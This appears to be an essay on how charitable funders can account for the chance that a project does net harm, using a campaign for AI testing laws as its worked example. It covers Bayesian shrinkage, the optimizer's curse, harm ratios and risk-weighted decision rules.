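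The post rejects this conclusion. Both probabilities round to 0.05%, and the post calls even writing them as different numbers "statistical malpractice". It advises people whose chance of success is smaller than their general uncertainty about the world to work on something closer to home. Its example is China's one-child policy, whose planners did not foresee that birth rates would fall anyway as the country grew richer. The policy did great harm for no benefit and distorted the population's balance of ages and sexes.

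The rounding argument doesn't work as arithmetic. The post starts from a 0.001% chance of helping 100,000 people, which is one person in expectation. Adding the uncertainty changes the figures to 51 people helped and 49 harmed, a net gain of two. Uncertainty that is equally likely to help or to harm cancels out. A commenter pointed out that one vote in a national election has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and people still have good reason to vote if they know which candidate is better. The commenter thought the post's example depended on doubt about whether the effect would be good or bad, not on the small probabilities. Someone else replied that over a long enough horizon nobody knows which candidate is better.

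A better reason for caution is that the project may not really be more likely to help than to harm. If both probabilities are off by a fiftieth in the wrong direction, the difference between them disappears, and nobody can estimate an action's effects on eight billion people that precisely. The funder needs to know how much of the estimated difference to believe when the likely error is many times larger.

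### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Karnofsky addressed this problem in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He asked readers to compare a restaurant that has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. For similar cases, the website BeerAdvocate gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. The same formula would rate the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. This method, called shrinkage, moves noisy estimates towards the average of their class, and moves the noisier ones further.

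Karnofsky's model for charities uses normal distributions. Before seeing an estimate, the funder believes that the true values of comparable projects have mean μ and standard deviation τ. This is the prior. The estimate X equals the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Combining them gives a new normal distribution, the posterior, with

posterior mean = μ + w(X − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

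posterior standard deviation = τσ/√(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between projects. The probability of harm is the share of the posterior distribution below zero. It equals Φ(−posterior mean/posterior standard deviation), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Suppose that comparable projects have a mean value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an analyst estimates the testing campaign's value at 3, with a standard error of 3. If one unit is about 33 points, this estimate equals the earlier +100. The estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the posterior mean is 0.3 units, or 10 points. With a posterior standard deviation of 0.95 units, the chance of harm is about 38%.

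Here the error is as large as the estimate, X. Karnofsky considers this typical of rough calculations. With the same prior, the posterior mean is X/(X² + 1), so when X is above 1, a larger estimate gives a smaller posterior mean.

| Estimate and its error | Posterior mean | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 40 | 0.02 | 49% |

The last row gives the p of 0.49 that people associate with Karnofsky's 2025 interview. A rough but very high estimate of a project's value can lead to near-even odds of net harm, even without a list of ways the project could backfire.

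Karnofsky contrasts this with the habit of multiplying an optimistic estimate by some cautious-looking figure such as 10%. Such a discount doesn't depend on how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. Even a 99.99% discount reduces an estimate of a million units to 100, whereas his formula reduces it to a millionth of a unit. A fixed 1 − 2p has the same flaw if the funder applies it to every raw estimate, because it multiplies a careful measurement and a wild guess by the same number.

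In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected to the normal prior. He noted that even health programmes do not follow a tidy distribution, since some do net harm and others save so much money that they almost pay for themselves. The shape of the prior can greatly change the adjusted estimate. With the prior used here, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to 1. If one project in 20 instead comes from a class with a standard deviation of 10, the same estimate shrinks only to 5.9, because the project could then plausibly be exceptional.

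*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts that an estimate can be too good to be true, but points out that several independent estimates can still support a high value. Four independent estimates of 3, each with an error of 3, give a posterior mean of 0.92 and cut the chance of harm to 13%. In a later post, GiveWell said the assumption that errors grow with the estimate applies only to back-of-the-envelope calculations.

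A former GiveWell analyst makes a more basic objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. A well-grounded prior needs a record of past estimates alongside measured results, and altruists rarely have such a record. The analyst argues that ignorance is not a probability distribution, and that inventing a prior only looks rigorous. This is a good reason not to treat the 38% as a measurement, but it does not make the raw estimate more reliable, because taking +100 literally amounts to assuming that true values of any size are equally likely. Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could write down the right prior for charities, and preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it.

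### Getting the prior from a base rate

A count of past projects can at least fix the prior's mean. If a share b of comparable projects do net harm, the mean must be τ × Φ⁻¹(1 − b), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With τ = 1 and the campaign's estimate of 3 ± 3, the results are:

| Share of harmful projects (b) | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 21% |
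| 40% | 0.25 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 60% | −0.25 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 70% | −0.52 | −0.17 | 57% |

If more than half of the projects in a class do harm, the prior mean is negative, but a favourable estimate can still make the posterior mean positive. The posterior mean turns negative when b, the harmful share, exceeds Φ(Xτ/σ²), which is 63% for this campaign. If the error were 6 instead of 3, the threshold would be 53%, and if it were 1, the threshold would be 99.9%. A precise estimate can therefore justify a project even when nearly all projects in its class do harm.

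The share b has to cover all comparable proposals, including those that looked bad from the start. The sign-error base rate covers only projects that somebody judged beneficial, so it already reflects some of the evidence from their estimates. Suppose half of all proposals are harmful and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 3. Then 40% of the proposals with positive estimates will be harmful. A funder who uses that 40% as b and then updates on the campaign's estimate gets a 29% chance of harm instead of the correct 38%, because the funder has counted the estimate's positive sign twice.

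### Choosing projects because they look good

Funders back the projects whose estimates look best, and this selection causes errors in both sign and size. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) worked out how large these errors are when scientists publish only statistically significant results. Their Type S error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Their exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

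Gelman and Carlin examined a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They considered a true difference of 2 points to be at the high end of what was plausible, because voters rarely change their minds much during a campaign. If the true difference is 2 points, a statistically significant result from such a study has a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and overstates the effect 9.7 times on average. Another study they examined found that the first-born children of very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than those of other parents. If the true difference is 0.1 points, a significant result has a 46% chance of having the wrong sign and overstates the effect 77 times on average.

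Gelman and Carlin found that exaggeration of an effect's size becomes a problem when a study has less than a 50% chance of detecting the true effect, while estimates with the wrong sign become common only when that chance is below 10%. A funder who checks only whether projects do more good than harm may therefore still greatly overestimate their benefits.

Suppose that half of all campaigns are truly worth +10 points and half −10, that estimates have a standard error of 100 points, and that a funder backs every campaign estimated at 100 or more. Then 42% of the funded campaigns will do harm, and the helpful ones will have an average estimate of about 155 points, more than 15 times their true value. Gelman and Carlin insist that the effect size used to check a study's design must come from outside the study, because the study's own inflated result makes the design look adequate. Likewise,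 a funder should not base the spread of its prior on what applicants promise.

Selection also inflates the estimate of whichever project looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three options that are all truly worth 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With thirty options, the excess is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* by Luke Muehlhauser. The excess shrinks when one option really is much better, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For three options whose true values are one unit apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average excess from 0.22 to 0.54.

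When every option is harmful, the optimizer's curse can make the top-ranked one look beneficial. If ten campaigns are each truly worth −20 points and the estimates have a standard error of 100 points, at least one campaign will look beneficial 99.6% of the time, and the highest estimate will average about +134. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, except that there ten funders each make one estimate, while here one funder reads all ten.

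Choosing the project with the highest estimate can be the right decision even when that estimate is too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the projects share a prior and their estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the values but keeps their order. Otherwise it can change the order. For example, an estimate of 3 with an error of 3 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend ranking options by their posterior means. If the prior is right, this also removes the expected disappointment, so the funder should not subtract anything more for having chosen the top-ranked project.

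### Counting the same doubt twice

Under the normal model, the campaign had a posterior mean of 0.3 and a 38% chance of harm. There are two ways to put that 38% into the symmetric discount as well, and both give the wrong answer.

Multiplying the raw estimate of 3 by 1 − 2p gives 0.74, or about 25 points, which is more than twice the correct value. The raw estimate is not G, the benefit if the campaign helps. In the posterior distribution, the campaign's average benefit when it helps is only 0.88, and its average harm when it backfires is 0.66. Weighting the benefit by 62% and the harm by 38%, then subtracting the harm from the benefit, gives the correct value of 0.3.

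Multiplying the posterior mean by 1 − 2p gives 0.07, or about 2.5 points, which is a quarter of the correct value. The posterior mean already includes every outcome below zero, so this multiplication counts the chance of harm twice.

To avoid both mistakes, the funder has to find out what the analyst's original figure meant. If +100 is the law's value when it works as intended, the estimate is conditional on success and the full discount applies. The campaign's lead was 0.23 after counting past cases and allowing for undiscovered considerations, so the campaign is worth 23 points. The benefit may still need shrinking, but towards the average for similar laws that worked, because p already covers those that backfired. If the laws that worked typically delivered half of what their supporters promised, G is 50 and the campaign is worth about 12 points.

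The analyst may instead have already subtracted the backfires that anyone could foresee. If the chance of those was 7/22, the analyst would have reported 36 points, not 100. That estimate leaves out only the undiscovered considerations. Two of them at 10% each multiply the value by 0.64, which again gives 23 points. A funder who applied the full discount to the 36 would get about 8 points and might turn down a good campaign.

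If the funder can't tell from the paperwork which kind of estimate it is, they can ask the analyst whether the figure would have been lower if officials had seemed more likely to treat a pass as proof of safety. If it wouldn't, the estimate is conditional on success. If it would, the funder should ask which other backfires the analyst included, and discount only for those left out.

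## When harm and benefit differ in size

The multiplier 1 − 2p is correct only if a backfire does exactly as much damage as a success does good. A testing law that goes wrong might cost 30 points or 900, and the campaign's value depends on which. The harm ratio, k, is the size of the harm divided by the size of the benefit, or H/G. The project is worth +G with probability 1 − p and −kG with probability p, so

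expected value = (1 − p)G − pkG = G[1 − p(1 + k)]

When k = 1, this is the symmetric discount again. The expected value is zero at the break-even probability, p = 1/(1 + k), and a project with a higher p does more harm than good on average. The table below applies the formula to the testing campaign, with G at 100 points. It uses a p of 0.40 for a typical campaign, and the values of 0.30 and 0.25 that followed from the favourable state trial.

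| Harm ratio (k) | Break-even probability | Value at p = 0.25 | Value at p = 0.30 | Value at p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% | 67.5 | 61 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 33% | 25 | 10 | −20 |
| 9 | 10% | −150 | −200 | −300 |

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the funder has to be more than 90% sure that the campaign helps. Mistakes in p also matter more as k grows. Each percentage point added to p lowers the estimated value by 1.3 points when k is 0.3, and by 10 points when k is 9.

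A funder who has a firm view of p but only a vague idea of k can solve the formula for the k at which a project breaks even. That value is (1 − p)/p, the odds that the project helps. At Wiblin's 60/40, the campaign is worth funding unless the average backfire is more than 1.5 times as large as the average success. At Karnofsky's 51/49, the limit is 1.04, so the expected benefit falls to zero if the average backfire is about 4% larger than the average success.

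### Adding the chance of no effect

If e is the chance that a project has any effect, its expected value is e × G[1 − p(1 + k)]. The sign still depends only on p and k.

The difference between a low e and a high p matters when a funder considers spending more on the same work. With a 30% chance of having an effect, p = 0.4 and k = 1, the campaign is worth 6 points. A second campaign on the same subject might have only half the chance of having an effect, because the first has already reached the legislators who were willing to listen. It would then be worth 3 points. If the chance of an effect instead stays at 30% but the second campaign irritates people, raising p to 0.55, it is worth −3. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model for dividing donations between charitable funds in which effectiveness declines as funding grows. It lists as a limitation that the model doesn't distinguish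 between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of a backfire.

An earlier model from the same research organisation, Rethink Priorities, includes all the terms in the formula. The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). It runs 150,000 simulations, each of which draws a value for every uncertain quantity and randomly selects whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. If these quantities are independent, the average is the same as multiplying by the probabilities, but the simulations also show how often a project does harm.

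According to users' notes on the tool, the default settings for a very large AI misalignment project, with a budget of at least $8 billion, gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it had one, the chance of helping was 70% and the chance of doing harm 30%. A backfire raised the probability of extinction by 30% as much as a success lowered it. In the formula, e is 0.027, p is 0.3 and k is 0.3:

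0.027 × G × [1 − 0.3 × 1.3] = 0.0165G

With k = 1, the result falls to 0.0108G. It reaches zero when k is about 2.3, so this project would still be worth doing on average if its backfires were twice as large as its successes.

Rethink Priorities' overview of the model describes this structure without listing the numbers. In the discussion below it, one user rounded the 2.7% chance of any effect to 3% and treated it as the chance of success. After applying further multipliers, the user estimated that the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. That calculation left out backfires. Including them and using the unrounded 2.7% lowers the estimate to about 0.33%, or 0.22% if k is 1.

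The default inputs are weak. Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in them, because its researchers had tried to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion but could not agree on the values. A user noticed that the defaults made the very large AI project more likely to fail than a small one, and a member of the team agreed that this looked wrong. Another member thought the large project's chance of having an effect should perhaps be higher and its chance of a good outcome lower, since a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up" one way or another.

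That correction could change the result a lot. At k = 0.3, raising e to 0.1 and p to 0.4 nearly triples the project's value, to 0.048G. At k = 2, the same change turns a gain of 0.0027G into a loss of 0.02G. The model is useful as a worked example of the formula, but its defaults are not evidence that k is 0.3.

### Does a low risk leave more room for harm?

One argument for a high k starts from the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is q without the project, the project can lower it by at most q and raise it by at most 1 − q. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey in which just over half of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to uncontrolled AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent. If q is 10%, the largest possible benefit is 10 percentage points and the largest possible harm is 90, a ratio of 9. If these were the only two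 possible outcomes, the project would break even at a p of 10%, or in general at a p equal to q.

A project's possible benefit is limited when the risk is already low. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a digest of a paper that disputes the enormous value often placed on preventing extinction, points out that halving a low risk is only a small reduction in absolute terms. But hardly any project comes near the limit on either benefit or harm. Rethink Priorities found it implausible that even a billion-dollar project would remove a significant part of any given threat, and an ordinary advocacy campaign is also very unlikely to make catastrophe certain. There is more room to raise a low risk than to lower it, but that doesn't determine how much a project will do either.

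To estimate the expected size of a harm or benefit, the funder must assume something about how projects affect the risk. One reasonable choice is that a success divides the odds of catastrophe by some factor and a backfire multiplies them by the same factor. Starting from a 10% risk, halving the odds lowers it to 5.3% and doubling them raises it to 18.2%, so k, the ratio of harm to benefit, is 1.7. If the factor is 1.01, which is closer to what one campaign could achieve, k is 1.01. The fact that the risk can rise further than it can fall therefore matters for projects that could change the risk a lot, and hardly at all for small ones.

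For someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, the possible harm is instead smaller than the possible benefit. At a q of 90%, comparing a doubling of the odds with a halving gives a k of about 0.6, because the probability of catastrophe can rise by at most 10 percentage points. Two funders who agree on how a campaign might change the odds could therefore still disagree about its harm ratio if they start from different values of q.

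### Rare outcomes that dominate the average

G and H are averages over all the ways a project might help or harm, so k can be very different from the ratio of harm to benefit in a typical case. If 99 backfires in 100 do 20 points of harm and the remaining one does 10,000, the average harm is about 120 points. With G at 100, k is 1.2, although almost every backfire is only a fifth as large as the average benefit.

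Distributions like this have heavy tails, meaning that rare extreme outcomes account for much of the average. People sometimes cite heavy tails as a reason to set k above 1, because a safety project might conceivably cause a catastrophe. But it might also prevent one, so the upper tail is heavy too.

The balance between benefit and harm can be close, as an example from the model behind the 2026 *Methodology* illustrates. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores several funds for a donor who cares about humans across all time horizons, including the far future. The AI fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰ on plain expected value. When the example discounts outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and ignores those above the 99.9th, the score drops to −2.71 × 10³¹, a loss about 25 times as large as the original gain. The same adjustment changes a biosecurity fund's score from 1.12 × 10³¹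 to −5.18 × 10²⁹, a loss about a twentieth as large as the original gain.

The adjustment subtracts about 28 × 10³⁰ from the AI fund's original score of only 1.1 × 10³⁰. That positive score is a small difference between two huge quantities, so overestimating the rare successes by about 4% would be enough to give it the wrong sign. Nobody knows the size of such tails to within 4%. Heavy tails on both sides are a reason to distrust any precise value of k, but they don't show whether it should be higher or lower than 1.

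The harm ratio, k, also has to stay separate from how strongly a funder wants to avoid doing harm, because k is an estimate of what would happen and that aversion is a value judgement. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes a "Downside Critical" setting that multiplies every outcome below zero by 5. A donor who chooses it for a project with a k of 0.3 will act as if k were 1.5, which lowers the break-even probability from 77% to 40%. If an analyst has already raised k out of caution without saying so, a donor who uses this setting will count the same caution twice.

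### Harms that get repaired and harms that spread

A harm that people notice and correct will be smaller than a benefit that lasts. Suppose a good testing law adds 10 points a year for ten years, while a bad one subtracts 10 points a year until legislators repeal it after three. Then k is 0.3, and the campaign for the law is worth 48 points at p = 0.4.

This depends on somebody noticing the harm. False assurance is hard to notice, because the people relying on the tests see nothing wrong until a model that passed does something dangerous. If legislators repeal only half of the bad laws after three years and the rest run for the full ten, the average harm is 65 points and the campaign's value falls to 34. If they repeal every bad law after three years but also repeal good laws after five, G is 50, k is 0.6 and the campaign is worth 18 points. The harm ratio is low only to the extent that legislators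 repeal bad laws sooner than good ones.

Some harms instead grow after the project ends. *Methodology* notes that in policy work a single bad action can damage related efforts, and that this may be most relevant to AI funders, because several groups are trying to influence policy in the same places. In the testing example, a bad law might do 100 points of direct harm and set back four related campaigns by 25 points each. This doubles the harm, and the campaign's estimated value falls from +20 to −20.

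But success can also spread. A testing law that works gives officials experience and makes the next proposal easier to pass. If that adds 50 points to the related campaigns, G becomes 150 against an H of 200, and the campaign is worth +10. An analyst who counts only the spillovers from failure will overestimate k. To justify a k above 1 on these grounds, the funder needs a reason to think that failure spreads further than success. Polarisation might be one, if an opposition party's anger lasts longer than an ally's gratitude.

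The permanence of extinction is not in itself a reason to raise k, because a project that causes extinction destroys the same future that it would save by preventing extinction. In its newer model, Rethink Priorities largely assumes that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk drops. Under that assumption, even a temporary change in risk can determine whether humanity has a long future, and this is equally true of increases and decreases. If extinction is the only outcome that matters, k is the average increase in risk from a backfire divided by the average reduction from a success.

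### Estimating k for the testing campaign

None of these arguments settles k for AI safety work in general. A funder can do better by listing the ways a particular project might backfire and estimating the harm from each. For the testing campaign, half of the backfires might come from false assurance and do 60 points of harm each. Another 30% might come from polarisation, at 200 points, and 20% from displacing a stronger bill, at 150. The average harm is then 120 points, which makes k 1.2. At p = 0.4, the campaign is worth 12 points, compared with 20 under the symmetric model.

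Breaking the harm down this way also shows that evidence can change p and k together. If the state trial's favourable result rules out false assurance, and was equally likely in all the other cases, p falls from 0.4 to 0.25. But the remaining backfires do more harm, averaging 180 points, so k rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The campaign is then worth 30 points, whereas a funder who updated only p would value it at 45.

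### When the stakes and the chance of harm vary together

Even if harm and benefit are equally large in every possible situation, an average p can give the wrong answer if the project is more likely to backfire when more is at stake.

Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI progress is slow, the campaign can change things by 1 unit for better or worse, and p is 0.2. In the other, progress is fast, the campaign can change things by 10 units for better or worse, and p is 0.6. The average p is 0.4 and the average stakes are 5.5 units. Applying the symmetric discount to these averages gives (1 − 0.8) × 5.5, or +1.1.

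The correct method is to calculate the campaign's value in each world and then take the average. The campaign is worth 0.6 × 1 = +0.6 in the slow world and −0.2 × 10 = −2 in the fast world. The average is −0.7, so the campaign does harm on balance. In the same proportions, a campaign with average stakes of 100 points would appear to be worth +20 but would actually be worth about −13.

The general rule treats the sign as +1 when the project helps and −1 when it harms:

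E[sign × stakes] = E[sign] × E[stakes] + covariance of sign and stakes

E[ ] means the average over all possibilities. The covariance is positive if high stakes tend to go with help and negative if they tend to go with harm. Here it is −0.7 minus 1.1, or −1.8. Multiplying an average discount by an average size assumes that the covariance is zero.

The covariance can also appear as a harm ratio. When the campaign in the example backfires, it is usually in the fast world, so the average harm is 7.75 units, compared with an average benefit of only 4 when it helps. The overall harm ratio k is therefore 1.94, even though it is 1 in each world, and the break-even probability is 34%, below the average p of 40%. An analyst who calculates G and H separately from the helpful and harmful outcomes has already accounted for the covariance, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

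Rethink Priorities' 2023 model draws every quantity independently, so it treats whether a project backfires as unrelated to how much is at stake. According to the model's overview, the value of reducing existential risk might be "massively negative" if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity settles space faster. Speed matters so much because people in the model expand at a constant rate in every direction. Expanding ten times as fast gives them a thousand times the volume of space, and so roughly a thousand times as many inhabited star systems.

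Such a future can dominate the total even if it is unlikely. If fast expansion has a probability of 1% and a thousand times the stakes of the other futures, it accounts for 91% of the expected stakes. Let p be 0.6 in that future and 0.3 in all the others, with k = 1 throughout. The average p is 0.303, which gives a naive value of +4.3. The true value is −1.6, because nearly all the stakes are in the future where p is 0.6.

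Rethink Priorities said that correlations between backfires and fast expansion were underexplored, but did not claim that they exist. It added that without a specific correlation to include, the version that assumes independence might be the best available. The size of the problem also depends on how far ahead the funder looks. By default, the model stopped after a thousand years and limited the population to what Earth could support, which removes the enormous variation in stakes. If k were 0.3 in every future, as in the default settings, p in the fast-expansion future would have to be above about 0.77 for that future to count against the project.

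For a testing law, the speed of AI progress is the more relevant link. Fast progress raises the stakes and could make tests out of date by the time officials rely on them, which would make the covariance negative. It could also produce frightening incidents that lead officials to take a failed test seriously, which would make it positive. A funder can avoid estimating the covariance by asking for p and the size of the effect separately under slow and fast progress, then averaging the results.

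### When the symmetric model is good enough

The simpler formula is adequate if no plausible value of k would change the decision. For a project that is small compared with the risk it addresses, with no special reason to expect lasting damage or quick repair, a range of 0.5 to 2 for k seems reasonable. The project breaks even at a p of 67% when k is 0.5 and 33% when k is 2, so its value is positive across the whole range if p is below 33% and negative if p is above 67%. Between those probabilities, the sign depends on k, and a funder who relies on the symmetric model is choosing a value of k without having thought about it.

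The typical testing campaign, at p = 0.4, falls in that middle region. The favourable trial lowers p to 0.25 and moves the campaign out of the region, but its value still varies from 62.5 points at k = 0.5 to 25 at k = 2. If the same money could do 30 points of good in global health, the campaign is the better choice only if k is below 1.8. The breakdown of backfires gave k = 1.8, so the two options tie. As in the symmetric model, a discount that all the candidates share doesn't change their ranking, provided it leaves their values positive.

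The range from 0.5 to 2 is too narrow for a project with a small chance of having an enormous effect, or one whose chance of backfiring rises with the stakes. A funder can keep a symmetric scale for ordinary cases and treat the extreme ones separately. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a similar approach at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where an investigator scores each application from −5 to +5. The fund also tries to screen out grants with a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks, and is especially concerned about work that might speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. The fund needs this screening because a scale that ends at −5 can't represent a harm ten times as large as the best possible benefit.

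## How sure of a benefit a project must be

With p at 0.4 and harm as large as benefit, the testing campaign has a 60% chance of gaining 100 points and a 40% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is +20, so a funder who cares only about expected value will back it unless the money could do more good elsewhere. Many people would still hesitate to support a law with a 40% chance of doing that much damage. They may want a robustness requirement, a rule under which a positive expected value is not enough to justify a project.

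The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. The theory does allow some caution about money, since someone who values a second $50 less than the first should prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100. This explanation is less useful to an altruist. Wilkinson points out in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that curing one more person of blindness seems equally valuable however many people doctors have already cured. A funder who counts value in this way needs another justification for being averse to risk.

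### A cap on the probability of harm

The simplest robustness requirement is to refuse any project with a p above some limit, such as 0.30, however large its expected value. A cap is easy to explain, and it stops an enormous claimed benefit from outweighing every doubt. The typical campaign fails this test before the favourable state trial but passes afterwards, because the trial lowered p to 0.25 or 0.30.

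A cap on p ignores the size of the harm. A project with a 35% chance of losing 10 points and a 65% chance of gaining 100 has an expected value of 61.5 points, but the cap rules it out. A project with a 5% chance of losing 3,000 points and a 95% chance of gaining 100 has an expected value of −55, but it passes. The cap therefore has to be applied in addition to requiring a positive expected value.

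The result also depends on what counts as one project. If a funder backs seven independent campaigns with a p of 0.4 each, there is a 29% chance that most of them do harm. With a cap of 30%, the funder would reject all seven as separate applications but approve them as a single one.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, proposes a rule that takes account of both probability and size. It starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement over it, weighted by a function of its probability. For a project with two possible outcomes:

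risk-weighted utility = worse value + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better value − worse value)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never falls as the chance rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², a 60% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.36, and the campaign scores −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28.

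Squaring the chance of success makes the score equal the average result if someone could run the project twice, independently, and had to keep the worse result. Both runs of the campaign would go well 36% of the time, and otherwise the funder would be left with −100.

Under this rule, the campaign needs a weight of one half to break even, which requires a 71% chance of benefit. In general, r(1 − p) must be at least k/(1 + k), where k is the harm ratio. The table compares the highest acceptable p under the two rules.

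| Harm ratio (k) | Highest p, expected value | Highest p, r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 18% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% |

With k = 1, the state trial leaves the campaign close to the limit. The campaign scores +12.5 if p is 0.25 and −2 if p is 0.30, so the decision depends on whether the funder updated on the trial before or after allowing for undiscovered considerations. If Zhang is right that actions aimed at the long-term future are at most 60% or 70% likely to turn out positive, none of them reaches the required 71%, and a funder who uses this rule should stop funding them unless their harms are smaller than their benefits.

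Buchak allows such weights because of choices that expected utility theory can't explain. Offered a choice between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the sure million. Offered a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most people take the chance of $5 million. No assignment of utilities to the three sums makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each. With r(x) = x², both choices make sense if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to the person as $1 million.

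Buchak stresses that r is neither a belief nor a desire. Two people can agree on every probability and the value of every outcome, yet differ on how much chance of a better outcome they would give up to protect themselves against the worst one. When the harm and benefit are equal in size, squaring has the same effect on the decision as counting the harm 2.4 times, so a funder who uses squaring should not also raise p or k out of caution.

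The theory gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 2. With an exponent of 1.5 the campaign would need a 63% chance of benefit, and with an exponent of 3 it would need 79%. Buchak leaves the choice to each person, which is reasonable when people gamble with their own money. It is less clear whose attitude to risk should count when a funder gambles on behalf of everyone a law will affect.

### When most projects change nothing

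The chance that a project has any effect can change whether its value is positive or negative under Buchak's rule, but not under expected value. With three or more outcomes, Buchak's formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as that better outcome.

If the campaign has a 30% chance of having any effect and p is 0.4, it has a 12% chance of losing 100 points, a 70% chance of changing nothing and an 18% chance of gaining 100. The chance of at least breaking even is 88%, so with squaring the score is:

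−100 + 0.88² × 100 + 0.18² × 100 = −19

The campaign's expected value is +6, but squaring nearly doubles the weight on the 12% chance of harm, to about 23%, and cuts the weight on the 18% chance of benefit to about 3%. To get a positive score, the campaign would need a p below 12%, compared with 29% when it was certain to have an effect. With only a 1% chance of an effect, p would have to be below 0.5%. This rule therefore makes it very hard to justify projects with a small chance of doing something important, at least when the outcomes are the changes that the project itself makes.

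### Duffy's comparison of risky and conservative projects

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy tested several such rules on real and hypothetical projects and distinguished three kinds of caution.

- Aversion to the worst states of the world favours whatever makes terrible outcomes less likely or less bad. Duffy applied Buchak's formula to eight possible states, which combined whether hens and shrimp are suffering immensely with whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.
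- Difference-making risk aversion is a dislike of one's own action doing no good, or doing harm. Duffy and a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck, modelled it by applying Buchak's formula to the change that the action makes.
- Ambiguity aversion is caution about actions whose probabilities are themselves very uncertain. In the model, the most pessimistic estimates of a project's effect get extra weight.

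The study included two made-up projects to reduce existential and other catastrophic risks. The "risky" project is less likely than the "conservative" one to have an impact, and its impact is less certain to be good, but its expected effect is larger. Duffy evaluated both projects assuming their effects last 100 to 1,000 years ("near-term") and again assuming they last 10,000 to 100,000 years ("long-term").

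The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 5 means a gain of at least 100,000 units of value, and −5 means a loss of at least 100,000. The units vary between columns, so sizes are best compared within a column, but a minus sign always means the project is worse than doing nothing.

| Project | Expected value | Moderate difference-making aversion | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion | Moderate aversion to worst states | Worst states and higher ambiguity aversion |
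|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Long-term conservative | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Near-term risky | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Near-term conservative | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long-term risky project has the highest expected value but ranks last under moderate difference-making aversion. The conservative project rarely backfires, so even pessimistic estimates of its effect are mostly positive, and its value stays well above zero even with higher ambiguity aversion. But moderate difference-making aversion makes its value negative too.

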